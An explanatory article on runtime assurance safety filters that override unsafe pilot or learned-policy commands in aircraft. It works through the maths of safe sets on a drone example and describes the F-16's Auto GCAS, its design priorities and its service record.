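# Runtime assurance for aircraft: filtering untrusted pilot and AI commands to prevent collisions

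## What a safety filter does and when a state counts as safe

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a method of keeping an aircraft safe by checking commands during flight and changing any that would break a safety limit, such as a command that would lead to a collision. A safety filter does this and passes all other commands through unchanged. It sits between the aircraft's controls and a command source that nobody has fully verified, which may be a human pilot, a complex autopilot, or a learned policy (a neural network trained to fly).

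Filters come in three main kinds. A switching filter passes the command unchanged or replaces it with a prepared recovery maneuver. An optimization-based filter looks for the safe command closest to the one it received. A blended filter mixes the command with the recovery maneuver in varying proportions. All three need a definition of a safe state and a way to test for it in a fraction of a second.

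### The filter in the control loop

An aircraft under ordinary feedback control runs in a cycle. Sensors measure its state (position, velocity, attitude and whatever else the model of the aircraft needs), the controller turns the state into a command, the actuators carry the command out, and the state changes. A safety filter adds one step between the controller and the actuators. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, describes the filter as a function that takes the current state x and the desired command u_des and returns u_act, the command that reaches the actuators.

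The filter must keep the aircraft within its safety limits and, subject to that, should keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. Closeness usually means the size of the difference between the two commands. Without the second aim, a filter could simply keep the aircraft parked, which would be safe but useless. Safety takes priority because the filter exists to prevent collisions, so it must not allow even occasional ones in order to interfere less. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies a filter to AI-assisted motor racing, similarly defines it as a supervisor that monitors continuously and adjusts planned actions only when necessary.

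Researchers have reinvented this device many times. Hobbs and colleagues list nine names for it, among them emergency braking, sandboxing and conflict resolution.

A system that only warns takes the same inputs as a filter but has no connection to the controls. The best-known example is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners. It tracks nearby aircraft, and when a collision threatens it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "level off", which the crew often fails to follow. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski report on nine million flight hours of European radar data. They classed only 38% of advisories as followed, and in 58% of cases the crew did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but even then crews flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.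 The full report behind the article, Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), adds that some aircraft fly every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that shows nearby traffic but issues no resolution advisories. Airbus offers a function that connects the advisory to the autopilot and flight director, a step toward a system that acts on its own warnings.

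Advice also can't prevent a collision if the crew never receives it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but altitude limits blocked the advisories that would have told the crew how to maneuver. A filter with the same limits would not have acted either. The accident is therefore weak support for overriding pilots, but it is a good reason to check when any protective system switches itself off.

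A filter is most clearly needed when the pilot cannot respond. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He did not respond to a recorded cockpit voice that called out the altitude and then told him to pull up, or to his instructor, who radioed three times for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a switching filter, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

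### Why nobody has to verify the command source

Commercial aviation standards allow the most serious failures about once per billion flight hours. Testing cannot realistically show that a learned policy meets such a standard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a hazard analysis for a hypothetical flight test of a neural network controller, estimates that this could require hundreds of billions of hours. Engineers would have to repeat the testing after every retraining. Human pilots are no easier to verify, though aviation has more experience with them.

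A safety filter can keep an aircraft safe throughout a flight if the aircraft starts in a safe state and if, from every safe state, the filter has at least one command available that leads to another safe state. At each step, the filter passes the desired command if it leads to a safe state, and otherwise substitutes one that does. The next state is therefore safe, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument holds whether the desired command comes from a test pilot, a neural network or a random number generator.

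Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the verification does not get harder as the command source (which they call the primary controller) grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the source changes.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, illustrates the point with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). The example pairs a fast sorting program that nobody can verify with a slow, verified one. The fast program is only allowed to rearrange the list, not to add, delete or alter items. A simple checker then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, whatever the fast sorter is, and Sha notes that this includes a human sorting by hand.

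Unlike a sorted list, which is easy to check, a pilot's command often can't be verified as the correct one for the task. Sha argues that it is enough to check whether the resulting state would still lie within the region where recovery is possible. If it might not, the system rejects the command; otherwise, the system accepts it, even though it may not be the correct one.

Runtime assurance moves the burden of proof from the unverified function to the filter. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the industry standard of that name, which covers runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, requires the filter's parts to have the same level of assurance that the unverified function would have needed. If the function demands the highest design assurance level, so do the monitor, the switch and the recovery maneuver. The approach is still worthwhile because those parts are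 much simpler than the function they guard.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against a filter if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, since a filter adds cost, components that can fail and openings for a cyberattack. They also say that RTA raises confidence in safety but doesn't replace the need for some confidence in the command source. Although the filter's guarantee holds for any source, it covers only the limits that engineers wrote into the filter. For example, a policy might circle aimlessly until the fuel runs low without violating any of them.

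### From factory software to aircraft

The idea began in factories. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture for plants and defense systems whose owners were afraid to change working software. In one of their anecdotes, a line manager blocks a change that had improved yield and quality in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought down the whole process. The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote. This led to what they called the upgrade paradox. If operators upgraded a minority of the computers, the old majority outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect, but if they upgraded a majority, a single bug could bring down the system. Simplex let operators install new modules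 while the system was running, and the system could survive errors in those modules.

Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and gave the Boeing 777 as an example already in service. Its normal controller uses sophisticated new software, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

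According to *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), the name "Run Time Assurance" came from Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, who developed a similar scheme for advanced flight control software around 2002. The study, done for the US Air Force, argued for shifting analysis and testing from the complex software to the mechanism that bounds it. ASTM, a standards organization, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. NASA has also issued guidelines, and *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on unmanned aircraft, describes the Simplex form of RTA as an emerging way to bring machine learning and other unverified software into aircraft.

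### Clear of the obstacle and already too late

The argument for the filter relies on the assumption that every safe state has a command leading to another safe state. Whether this is true depends on how we define "safe", and it is false under the obvious definition.

If a state counts as safe whenever the aircraft is breaking no limit, some "safe" states will still lead unavoidably to a violation. Engineers write each limit as a function of the state that must not become negative, and the states that satisfy all the limits form the constraint set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 m from the lead aircraft. The constraint set contains every state in which the separation minus 30 m is zero or more, whatever the velocities. It therefore includes a wingman who is 31 m away and closing fast, even if no turn, climb or descent could now prevent a violation.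 Their other example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is still within its constraint set because it has not yet hit anything.

The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the aircraft can keep its limits for all future time. Three definitions make this exact:

- A set of states is *forward invariant* under a given control law if the aircraft, starting anywhere in the set and following that law, never leaves it.
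- A set is *control invariant* if some control law exists, within what the actuators can deliver, that makes the set forward invariant.
- The *viability kernel* is the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set. It is the largest safe set that any filter could achieve. From a state outside it, every possible command leads sooner or later to a violation.

Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the aircraft and its control law, so the same aircraft has different safe sets under different recovery maneuvers. The safe set differs from the constraint set because the actuators have limits; if an aircraft could stop instantly, it would be safe anywhere short of the wall.

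### A drone and a wall

We can measure the difference with a simple example, which we will use for all three kinds of filter. A drone is flying straight at a wall d = 20 m away, with a closing speed of v = 10 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to a = 5 m/s², and its pilot is holding the stick full forward.

Braking at the limit, the drone needs v/a seconds to stop, which is 2 s here. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a), or 10 m. What remains between the drone and the wall after the hardest possible stop is the stopping margin:

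h = d − v²/(2a) = 20 − 100/10 = 10 m

The state is safe as long as h is zero or more. If the drone is hovering or backing away, it needs no stopping distance, so the margin is d. Setting h to zero gives the highest safe speed at any distance, v = √(2ad). At 20 m that is √200, about 14.1 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a vehicle with an acceleration limit of one unit; the version here differs only in using physical units.

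Under full braking, the margin h stays constant, because each meter the drone flies also shortens its stopping distance by a meter. A drone that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0. In other words, the set of states with h ≥ 0 is forward invariant under full braking. No command stops the drone sooner, so this set is also the viability kernel.

With the pilot's stick full forward, the 10 m margin is gone in about 0.45 s. The drone is then moving at 12.2 m/s, 15 m from the wall, and needs all 15 m to stop. If the stick stays forward, the drone hits the wall about a second later. Throughout that second it is still in clear air, and therefore in the constraint set, but no command can prevent the collision.

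The 1995 Simplex report illustrated the safety margin as the distance to the edge of a cliff. For something that cannot stop at once, that distance overstates the margin, so the stopping distance, v²/(2a), has to be subtracted. The stopping distance depends on the recovery maneuver. If the designers chose a gentler stop at 2.5 m/s², the drone would need 20 m to stop from its present speed. Its margin would already be zero, and the filter would have to act at once, even though the drone could brake twice as hard.

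### Finding the safe set by formula or by simulation

One line of algebra describes the drone's entire safe set. In this explicit approach, someone works out a function h in advance, and the onboard computer only has to evaluate it. Engineers can check a proposed h with Nagumo's theorem. Under some smoothness conditions, the set where h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if h is not decreasing at any point of the boundary h = 0 under the given control law. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast the margin may shrink, also build on functions like h.

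The formula is hard to find when there are many state variables. The drone has two, the two aircraft in the formation example have eight between them, and a realistic model of a single aircraft can have more. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set, but as *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) points out, it scales poorly as the number of variables grows. On a grid with 100 points per variable, the drone takes 10,000 points and the formation takes 10¹⁶. Other methods need less computation but may find a smaller set. A smaller set is still safe, but it makes the filter override the pilot earlier than necessary.

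The implicit approach tests only the aircraft's current state, so it needs no formula for the whole safe set. It relies on a backup controller and a backup set. The backup controller is a predefined control law, such as braking or turning away, and the backup set is a small set of states in which that controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. For a drone or a helicopter, the backup set can be a hover in a clear place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers may use a circling path or level flight away from the hazard. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a more general method, which uses a small region around a steady condition, where a simple feedback law can hold the vehicle.

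The onboard computer then simulates the backup maneuver from the current state over a fixed time T, the backup horizon. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, an account of flight tests with an F-16, express the test as a single number, the smaller of two quantities:

- the lowest value that the safety function takes at any moment of the simulated maneuver;
- the value of the backup set's own function at time T, which is negative if the maneuver ends outside the backup set.

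If that number is zero or more, the aircraft could fly the maneuver without breaking a limit and end in the backup set. A simulation lasting a few seconds therefore certifies safety for all time, because the aircraft can stay safely in that set after T. For the drone, the simulation shows 2 s of full braking followed by a hover 10 m from the wall, which matches the formula.

Simulating one maneuver is far easier than computing an invariant set in eight dimensions. Simulation also adapts better to changes in the surroundings. If a new obstacle appears, the computer adds it to the simulation, whereas a precomputed set may need to be recomputed. One drawback is that the aircraft must run the simulation repeatedly in flight.

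The horizon also limits what the test can approve. With T set to 1 s, the drone can slow by only 5 m/s before the simulation ends, so any state with a closing speed above 5 m/s fails, even one a kilometer from the wall. To approve the full 14.1 m/s at 20 m, the horizon must be at least 2.8 s. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer forecast is less reliable, because noise and model errors have more time to grow. A computer also checks the simulated path only at separate instants, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them. In practice, finer time steps or an extra buffer address this problem.

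If the backup set contains only a perfect hover, with a speed of exactly zero, the slightest gust takes the drone out of it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend either a larger region around the hover or a backup controller that pulls the aircraft back when it drifts.

Most implicit designs combine the two approaches, using a modest backup set computed before flight and a simulation that connects the current state to it. The larger the backup set, the shorter the simulation can be. If the set contained every state of interest, no simulation would be needed and the design would be explicit.

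The backup controller itself may be unverified, because the monitor simulates each proposed recovery and checks the result before relying on it. If the controller then fails to find a safe path, the aircraft can still follow the last path that passed the check all the way into the backup set.

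## Switching to a recovery maneuver, and the fighter-jet system that does it

A switching filter outputs either the desired command or the backup controller's command. Engineers also call this design the Simplex architecture, after the factory software that introduced it. The filter needs only a yes-or-no test at each control step, which suits the modest computers on older aircraft. Pilots can also learn in advance exactly what it will do. Auto GCAS has worked this way on F-16s since 2014.

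### Testing the next state

Hobbs and colleagues give two versions of the algorithm. Both start with a probe step. From the current state x and the desired command u_des, the computer predicts x′, the state that the aircraft would reach one step later. If x′ passes a safety test, the filter outputs u_des. If it fails, the filter outputs the backup controller's command for the current state. The two versions use different tests:

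- The *region-based* filter takes the explicit approach. It checks whether x′ lies in a safe set that engineers worked out before the flight and that is forward invariant under the backup controller. For the drone, this means checking that the stopping margin h at x′ is zero or more.
- The *simulation-based* filter takes the implicit approach. It simulates the backup controller for N steps from x′ and checks that the path breaks no limit and ends in the backup set.

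The region-based version keeps the aircraft safe because both possible outputs leave it in the safe set. The filter accepts a command only after checking that the resulting state is in the set, and the backup controller never takes the aircraft out of it.

In the simulation-based version, if the current state passes the test and the filter rejects the pilot's next command, the next state also passes. Passing means that a safe recovery of N steps, ending in the backup set, begins at the current state. After the aircraft flies the first step of that recovery, N − 1 steps remain, but the test requires N. The aircraft can spend the extra step inside the backup set because the backup controller keeps it there. If the aircraft could drift out of the backup set, the extra step might be unsafe and the new state might fail the test.

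Both proofs assume that the computer predicts the next state exactly. No model is that accurate, so designers use a smaller set than the one they have proved safe, leaving a buffer between the two. If a gust pushes the aircraft into the buffer, the backup controller should bring it back to the smaller set, as with the hover, because the next gust could push it out of the larger one.

A filter can also hold several backup maneuvers. It passes the pilot's command as long as at least one of them still works, and engages the last working maneuver just before that one would stop working. This lets the filter wait longer to intervene than it could with any single maneuver.

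Recovery is harder when an aircraft must respect several limits at once, such as avoiding the ground while staying inside a geofence, a boundary in space that it must not cross. Designers can give each limit its own monitor and recovery maneuver, which keeps the parts easy to verify, but the switch then needs a rule for choosing between maneuvers when two monitors trigger together. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so it might cross the geofence to climb away from a hill. A single integrated system could look for a maneuver that respects both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it would cost much more and take longer to build.

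The backup controller can be a person. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, describes a Learjet and the X-62A VISTA, two aircraft at the Air Force's test pilot school that experimental autonomy software flies within reduced limits. If an aircraft exceeds these limits, the system switches control to a human pilot.

### Keeping the last verified plan

Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify the backup controller. Some put most of the verification effort into the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, so that the primary controller needs less. Others assume nothing about the backup controller and check each recovery plan during flight. Hobbs and colleagues say either approach can provide formal guarantees.

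Checking plans in flight works because the computer always holds one complete, verified plan that starts from the aircraft's current state. At every step:

1. The computer predicts x′, the state that the pilot's command would produce.
2. The planner proposes a recovery from x′.
3. The monitor checks that the aircraft can fly the proposed path, that the path breaks no limit and that it ends in the backup set.
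4. If the proposal passes, the filter passes the pilot's command and stores the new plan in place of the old one. If the proposal fails, or the planner produces nothing in time, the filter flies the next step of the stored plan.

Either way, the aircraft finishes the step with a verified plan that starts from where it is now. A poor planner makes the filter intervene more often than it needs to, but it can't make the filter accept an unsafe plan.

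The filter must find a recovery before it passes the pilot's command. If it passed the command first, the later search might fail, and the stored plan would be useless because it starts from a state the aircraft has already left.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the method with a spacecraft that must stay at least half a kilometer from another. Its backup planner is a numerical optimizer that searches for a route to a safe orbit. The filter rejects any command that would leave the optimizer unable to find one. In another design they describe, the backup controller is a neural network that approximates an optimal control policy.

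The monitor, the aircraft model, and the software that follows the stored plan still need verification. The plan's safety also depends on the accuracy of the map it was checked against. If a new obstacle blocks the stored path, the guarantee lapses until the planner finds another route.

### The drone, one tenth of a second at a time

The drone from the earlier example is 20 m from a wall and closing at 10 m/s, with its pilot holding the stick full forward. It can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s², and its stopping margin is h = d − v²/(2a). Suppose a region-based filter runs every 0.1 s, with full braking as its backup controller.

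| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to wall (m) | Margin now (m) | Margin after one more forward step (m) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.0 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 7.95 | full forward |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 18.98 | 7.95 | 5.80 | full forward |
| 0.2 | 11.0 | 17.90 | 5.80 | 3.55 | full forward |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | 16.78 | 3.55 | 1.20 | full forward |
| 0.4 | 12.0 | 15.60 | 1.20 | −1.25 | full braking |

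Each forward step reduces the margin because the drone gets closer to the wall and also needs more room to stop. For a step of length Δt, the loss is 2vΔt + aΔt², which here equals 0.2v + 0.05. At 12 m/s the loss is 2.45 m, more than the 1.2 m of margin left, so the filter rejects the command and brakes from 12 m/s with 15.6 m to go.

At 0.4 s, the margin is still positive, so a filter that tested only the current state would pass one more forward command. The drone would then hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s despite full braking. A filter can safely test only the current state if its threshold is at least the most margin the drone can lose in one step, which is 2.45 m at this speed.

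Under full braking the margin stays at 1.2 m. What happens next depends on when the filter returns control to the pilot.

A *latched* filter keeps control until a separate release condition is met. If the condition is that the drone has stopped, the drone brakes for 2.4 s and comes to rest 1.2 m from the wall. An *unlatched* filter returns control as soon as the pilot's command passes the test again. As the drone slows, a forward step uses less of the margin. At 5.5 m/s it uses only 1.15 m, so the filter passes the command again. The drone speeds up to 6 m/s, leaving a margin of 0.05 m, and the filter then brakes it to a stop 0.05 m from the wall.

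Neither filter lets the drone hit the wall, but the unlatched one produces 1.3 s of hard braking, 0.1 s of full thrust and then hard braking again. It also stops the drone 5 cm from the wall, which is exactly the distance another forward step would use up. Whether the filter allows that step depends on how the computer rounds its numbers, which is another reason for a buffer.

The drone gets only one such jolt on its way to the wall because braking holds the margin constant. If the backup controller kept thrusting backward after the stop, it would regain a few centimeters of margin. The pilot's command would then pass and use up that margin, and the backup controller would take over again. With 0.1 s steps, the drone would switch between full forward and full reverse more than twice a second as long as the pilot held the stick. Engineers call this rapid switching *chatter*. Hobbs and colleagues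 list worn actuators, interruptions to onboard equipment and an unpleasant ride for passengers among its harmful effects.

Designers can reduce chatter with hysteresis, where the filter returns control only when the margin is well above the level at which it took over. A latch is stricter and holds the backup maneuver until a release condition is met. The choice of condition matters because a latch also keeps control from a pilot who has already seen the obstacle and let go of the stick. The filter might release control after a fixed time or once the aircraft reaches a particular configuration, or a person might have to assess the problem and return control. Some faults require a supervised computer reset.

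### How Auto GCAS recovers a jet

Auto GCAS is a simulation-based switching filter with a latch, designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented or unconscious. The developers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also applies the term to an aircraft that reaches a point where the pilot can no longer save it, such as deep inside a box canyon. Such an aircraft is still in the constraint set but has left the safe set.

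The system compares the terrain below with the path the jet would follow if the recovery maneuver began now. It takes the terrain from stored digital elevation data and adds a buffer. In an early test version, the computer simulated the roll with a full model of the jet's motion and then switched to a simpler model of its pitch response for the pull-up.

The system acts only when the recovery path predicted by the computer touches the buffered terrain, so a steep dive alone does not trigger it. A pilot diving at a target from 20,000 feet is headed for the ground but still has plenty of room to recover. When the system does act, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, with the wings producing lift equal to five times the jet's weight. It returns control as soon as the jet is on course to clear the terrain.

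We can estimate how much height the pull-up needs. For an aircraft diving at angle γ and pulling a load factor n at constant speed v, the height lost after the wings are level is

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots (206 m/s) in a 45° dive, a 5 g pull loses about 300 m. A 2 g pull loses about 1,100 m, so a system limited to 2 g would have to act much earlier. The estimate leaves out the roll and the time that the jet takes to build up to 5 g. At this speed and angle, each second of delay costs another 146 m.

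This is a problem for light aircraft, whose certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports on 53 test flights of a version for general aviation. The early results suggest that a gentler system can still keep unnecessary interventions rare if it has several escape paths to choose from, so that it can turn away from a hill instead of having to climb over it.

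In the F-22's simpler version, the pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the system treats it as the ground, whatever the terrain below. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* contrasts this with the F-16 and F-35, where the recovery altitude changes with the terrain throughout the flight.

The 2016 rescue in Arizona shows the whole sequence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* gives the date as May 5 and describes the student as a pilot from an allied nation. The jet was flying at over 400 knots when he passed out. Auto GCAS took over at about 9,000 feet, as his instructor made the third radio call, because it calculated that a recovery started any later might not clear the ground. The system had no sensor for consciousness, so the same test would have triggered the same maneuver if he had been awake and looking at the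 wrong instrument.

That August, he and his instructor visited the engineers and test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. According to Air Force Reserve Command, they met in an auditorium named for Major Aaron George, who died with a photographer, Judson Brohmer, in 2001 when their F-16, which did not have the system, flew into the ground.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order might seem counterintuitive, but say it was critical to getting the system accepted.

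"Do no harm" comes first because the system can take over the controls on any flight, while most flights never come close to the ground by mistake. Even a small rate of wrong interventions could cause more accidents than the system prevents. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation unit, which measures the jet's attitude. Given wrong attitude data, the system might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

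Several conditions therefore block an automatic recovery:

- A subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on has failed.
- The jet is refueling in the air, where a sudden pull-up could hit the tanker.
- The jet is flying too slowly. At half the speed, a wing can produce only a quarter of the lift, so the planned 5 g may not be available. The system tells the pilot when this condition applies.
- The angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already very high, and pulling harder could make the jet uncontrollable.
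- The jet is landing, when it approaches the ground on purpose.

The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off.

The filter's guarantee does not cover these conditions. The proof for a switching filter requires the backup maneuver to be available in every safe state, but a slow jet close to a hillside may have no protection. LeClair and colleagues argue that in light aircraft, unusual speed, bank or pitch should not stop the system from acting, even if the recovery is then less likely to succeed. Attempting a doubtful recovery is better than doing nothing when the alternative is a crash. The F-16's restrictions make more sense for a jet whose pilot may be flying at extreme angles on purpose.

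The case for "do not interfere" rests on experience with earlier warning systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) noted that controlled flight into terrain was still the Air Force's leading cause of aircraft losses despite a decade of work on the problem. The paper identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off.

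Pilots will probably have even less patience with a system that takes over the controls. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, an automatic pull-up with no collision ahead, would probably be enough to make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Ranking noninterference above collision prevention may therefore prevent more collisions. Suppose a cautious version would prevent every collision while it is on, but pilots switch it off for half their flying. A version that intervenes later and prevents only 90% of collisions would prevent far more overall if pilots left it on.

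The comparison depends on pilots being able to turn the system off. If nobody could, false fly-ups would still disrupt missions and might endanger a jet flying in close formation, but they would not leave later flights unprotected. Designers of a filter for an autonomous drone could therefore reasonably choose a different order.

### How late is late enough

To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The developers of Auto GCAS used time to define a nuisance activation. Earlier designers had tried to use height above the ground, but 1,000 feet is ample in level flight and may already be too low in a steep dive.

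The measure, *time available*, is the time left before the recovery would have to begin. At zero, a jet that began its recovery immediately would just scrape the ground. In the dive described above, the jet is descending at 146 m/s, so a time available of 1.5 s corresponds to about 220 m of extra height.

A 1995 flight study set the threshold. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, pilots flew toward the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and load factors, and triggered an aggressive recovery when they would not have been comfortable waiting any longer. After every run they rated the timing of the recovery, their anxiety and how precise and aggressive the maneuver was. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the anxiety ratings helped identify runs in which a pilot had acted sooner or later than intended.

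From these runs the researchers set the criterion at 1.5 s. They count a recovery as nuisance-free if the system acts less than 1.5 s before the last possible recovery, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Lyons and colleagues call this 1.5 s interval the *nuisance budget*. The system has to start its maneuver within the interval, which must also cover its terrain buffer and any allowance for errors in the jet's position and predicted path. With less accurate maps or navigation, the designers would have to accept either more nuisance recoveries or a greater risk of hitting the ground.

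The recovery must also be aggressive, because pilots in the study judged the timing of a maneuver that used much of the jet's capability. A gentle climb started at the same moment might not clear the terrain, and pilots would find one started early enough to work a nuisance. Lyons and colleagues report that the same timing criterion applies to all aircraft, since they differ in how hard they can pull. An airliner and a fighter would then share the 1.5 s criterion, although the airliner would start its recovery much higher.

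The study measured alert pilots who expected to pull up. That is the right comparison for judging what such pilots would consider premature, but it doesn't measure how often nuisances occur on real missions. Pilots also add their own safety margin when visibility is poor or the air is rough, so a recovery that seems late enough on a clear day might seem very late in cloud.

Low-level missions need even smaller buffers, so the pilot can choose between two settings. The "norm" setting has buffers that suit most flying. The "min" setting shrinks them so that the pilot can fly close to the terrain without triggering the system, but gives less protection. On either setting, two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as an activation approaches, so an alert pilot can pull up first.

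### The service record

Before the Air Force put Auto GCAS into service, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups. Air Combat Command reports that none failed. If those fly-ups were a fair sample of real emergencies, the result would be consistent with a failure rate from zero to about 0.2%. But test crews chose the conditions, so the result is weaker evidence about rare combinations of speed, attitude and terrain that the crews didn't think to test.

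According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's fact page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Together, the two figures imply that it could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths. But Lyons and colleagues describe the 98% as a design target based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate from service.

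By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system. One early recovery ended just over 500 feet above the ground. Less than two months later, the system saved a second pilot, over the Mediterranean. The May 2016 rescue was the fourth save. Lockheed Martin (2019), which helped develop the system, credited it with saving eight F-16 pilots by July 2019. The latest official count, which Castrejon gave for AFRL in June 2023, is 13 lives and 12 aircraft saved.

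Other official figures are higher. In The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), an official named Crowell said that 15 people were alive because of the system. The difference probably comes from three incidents in F-22s, which the Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin classify differently:

- In June 2020, a disoriented pilot in cloud over Alaska rolled the jet to 135° of bank, past vertical, and let the nose drop. Auto GCAS took over at 13,520 feet above sea level, and the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended. The Safety Center and Lockheed Martin both count this as a save.
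- In March 2021, a pilot searching for an opponent during dogfight practice over the Pacific dived toward the water at about 800 miles per hour. The Safety Center says that Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 feet and counts it as a save.
- In December 2016, a pilot descending over the Gulf of Mexico recovered by hand after the system sounded an alert. The Safety Center counts this as a save too, because the pilot had been unaware of the danger.

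Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaska incident. It cites an internal Defense Department analysis and says it lacked the data to examine the three F-22 cases the way it examines F-16 activations. Leaving out the other two would lower the count from 15 people to 13. The Gulf incident is the weakest evidence of the three for switching filters, because the system warned the pilot but never took control.

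Counting a save always requires judging what the pilot would have done without the system. There is little doubt that an unconscious student in a dive would have crashed, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. The totals also cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because they leave out equipped jets that hit the ground, whether because the system failed, the pilot had turned it off, or a blocking condition applied.

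### Aircraft that fly without it

The clearest gap in protection is that some aircraft do not have the system. Popular Science, citing the Air Force Safety Center, reports that Auto GCAS is installed on all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. Air Combat Command reports that the Air Force first approved the software for selected F-15s and F-16s with digital computers that could run it, which may explain why the other F-16s did not get it. The pilot saved over the Mediterranean had known the pilots killed in the two most recent F-16 accidents. In a letter quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that both accidents "may have been preventable" if the Air Force had installed the system earlier.

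Israel is adding a system of this kind to its F-16s. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that the defense ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that detects an impending crash and takes control, even if the pilot is unconscious.

The F-35 began receiving Auto GCAS in July 2019, seven years ahead of schedule. In one test that June, a pilot flew an F-35C through West Virginia to confirm that the system gave no false collision warnings during realistic low flying.

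The US Navy has been slower. Its Super Hornet fighters and Growlers, the electronic-warfare version of the same jet, have a system that warns the pilot about terrain but cannot take control. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that pilots and safety advocates have pushed for a change, and that the pressure grew after a Growler crashed near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing both crew members. Congress had already called for safety improvements in its defense act for 2019. The Navy asked for $18 million for the work in its fiscal 2026 budget request and conceded that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades", as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) also reports.

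The Navy and Marine Corps began with the older Hornets. Their version, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System, adds an automatic recovery that levels the wings, pulls up and returns control at a safe altitude to the existing warnings. One Navy test squadron flew 32 flights to test dives and recoveries, while another flew 16 over flat desert and mountains to look for false activations. With a further 16 flights, the squadrons completed 177 test points. Naval Aviation News (2026) describes the result as a step toward Auto GCAS on the Super Hornet and Growler, where the same squadrons will apply what they learned from the older jets.

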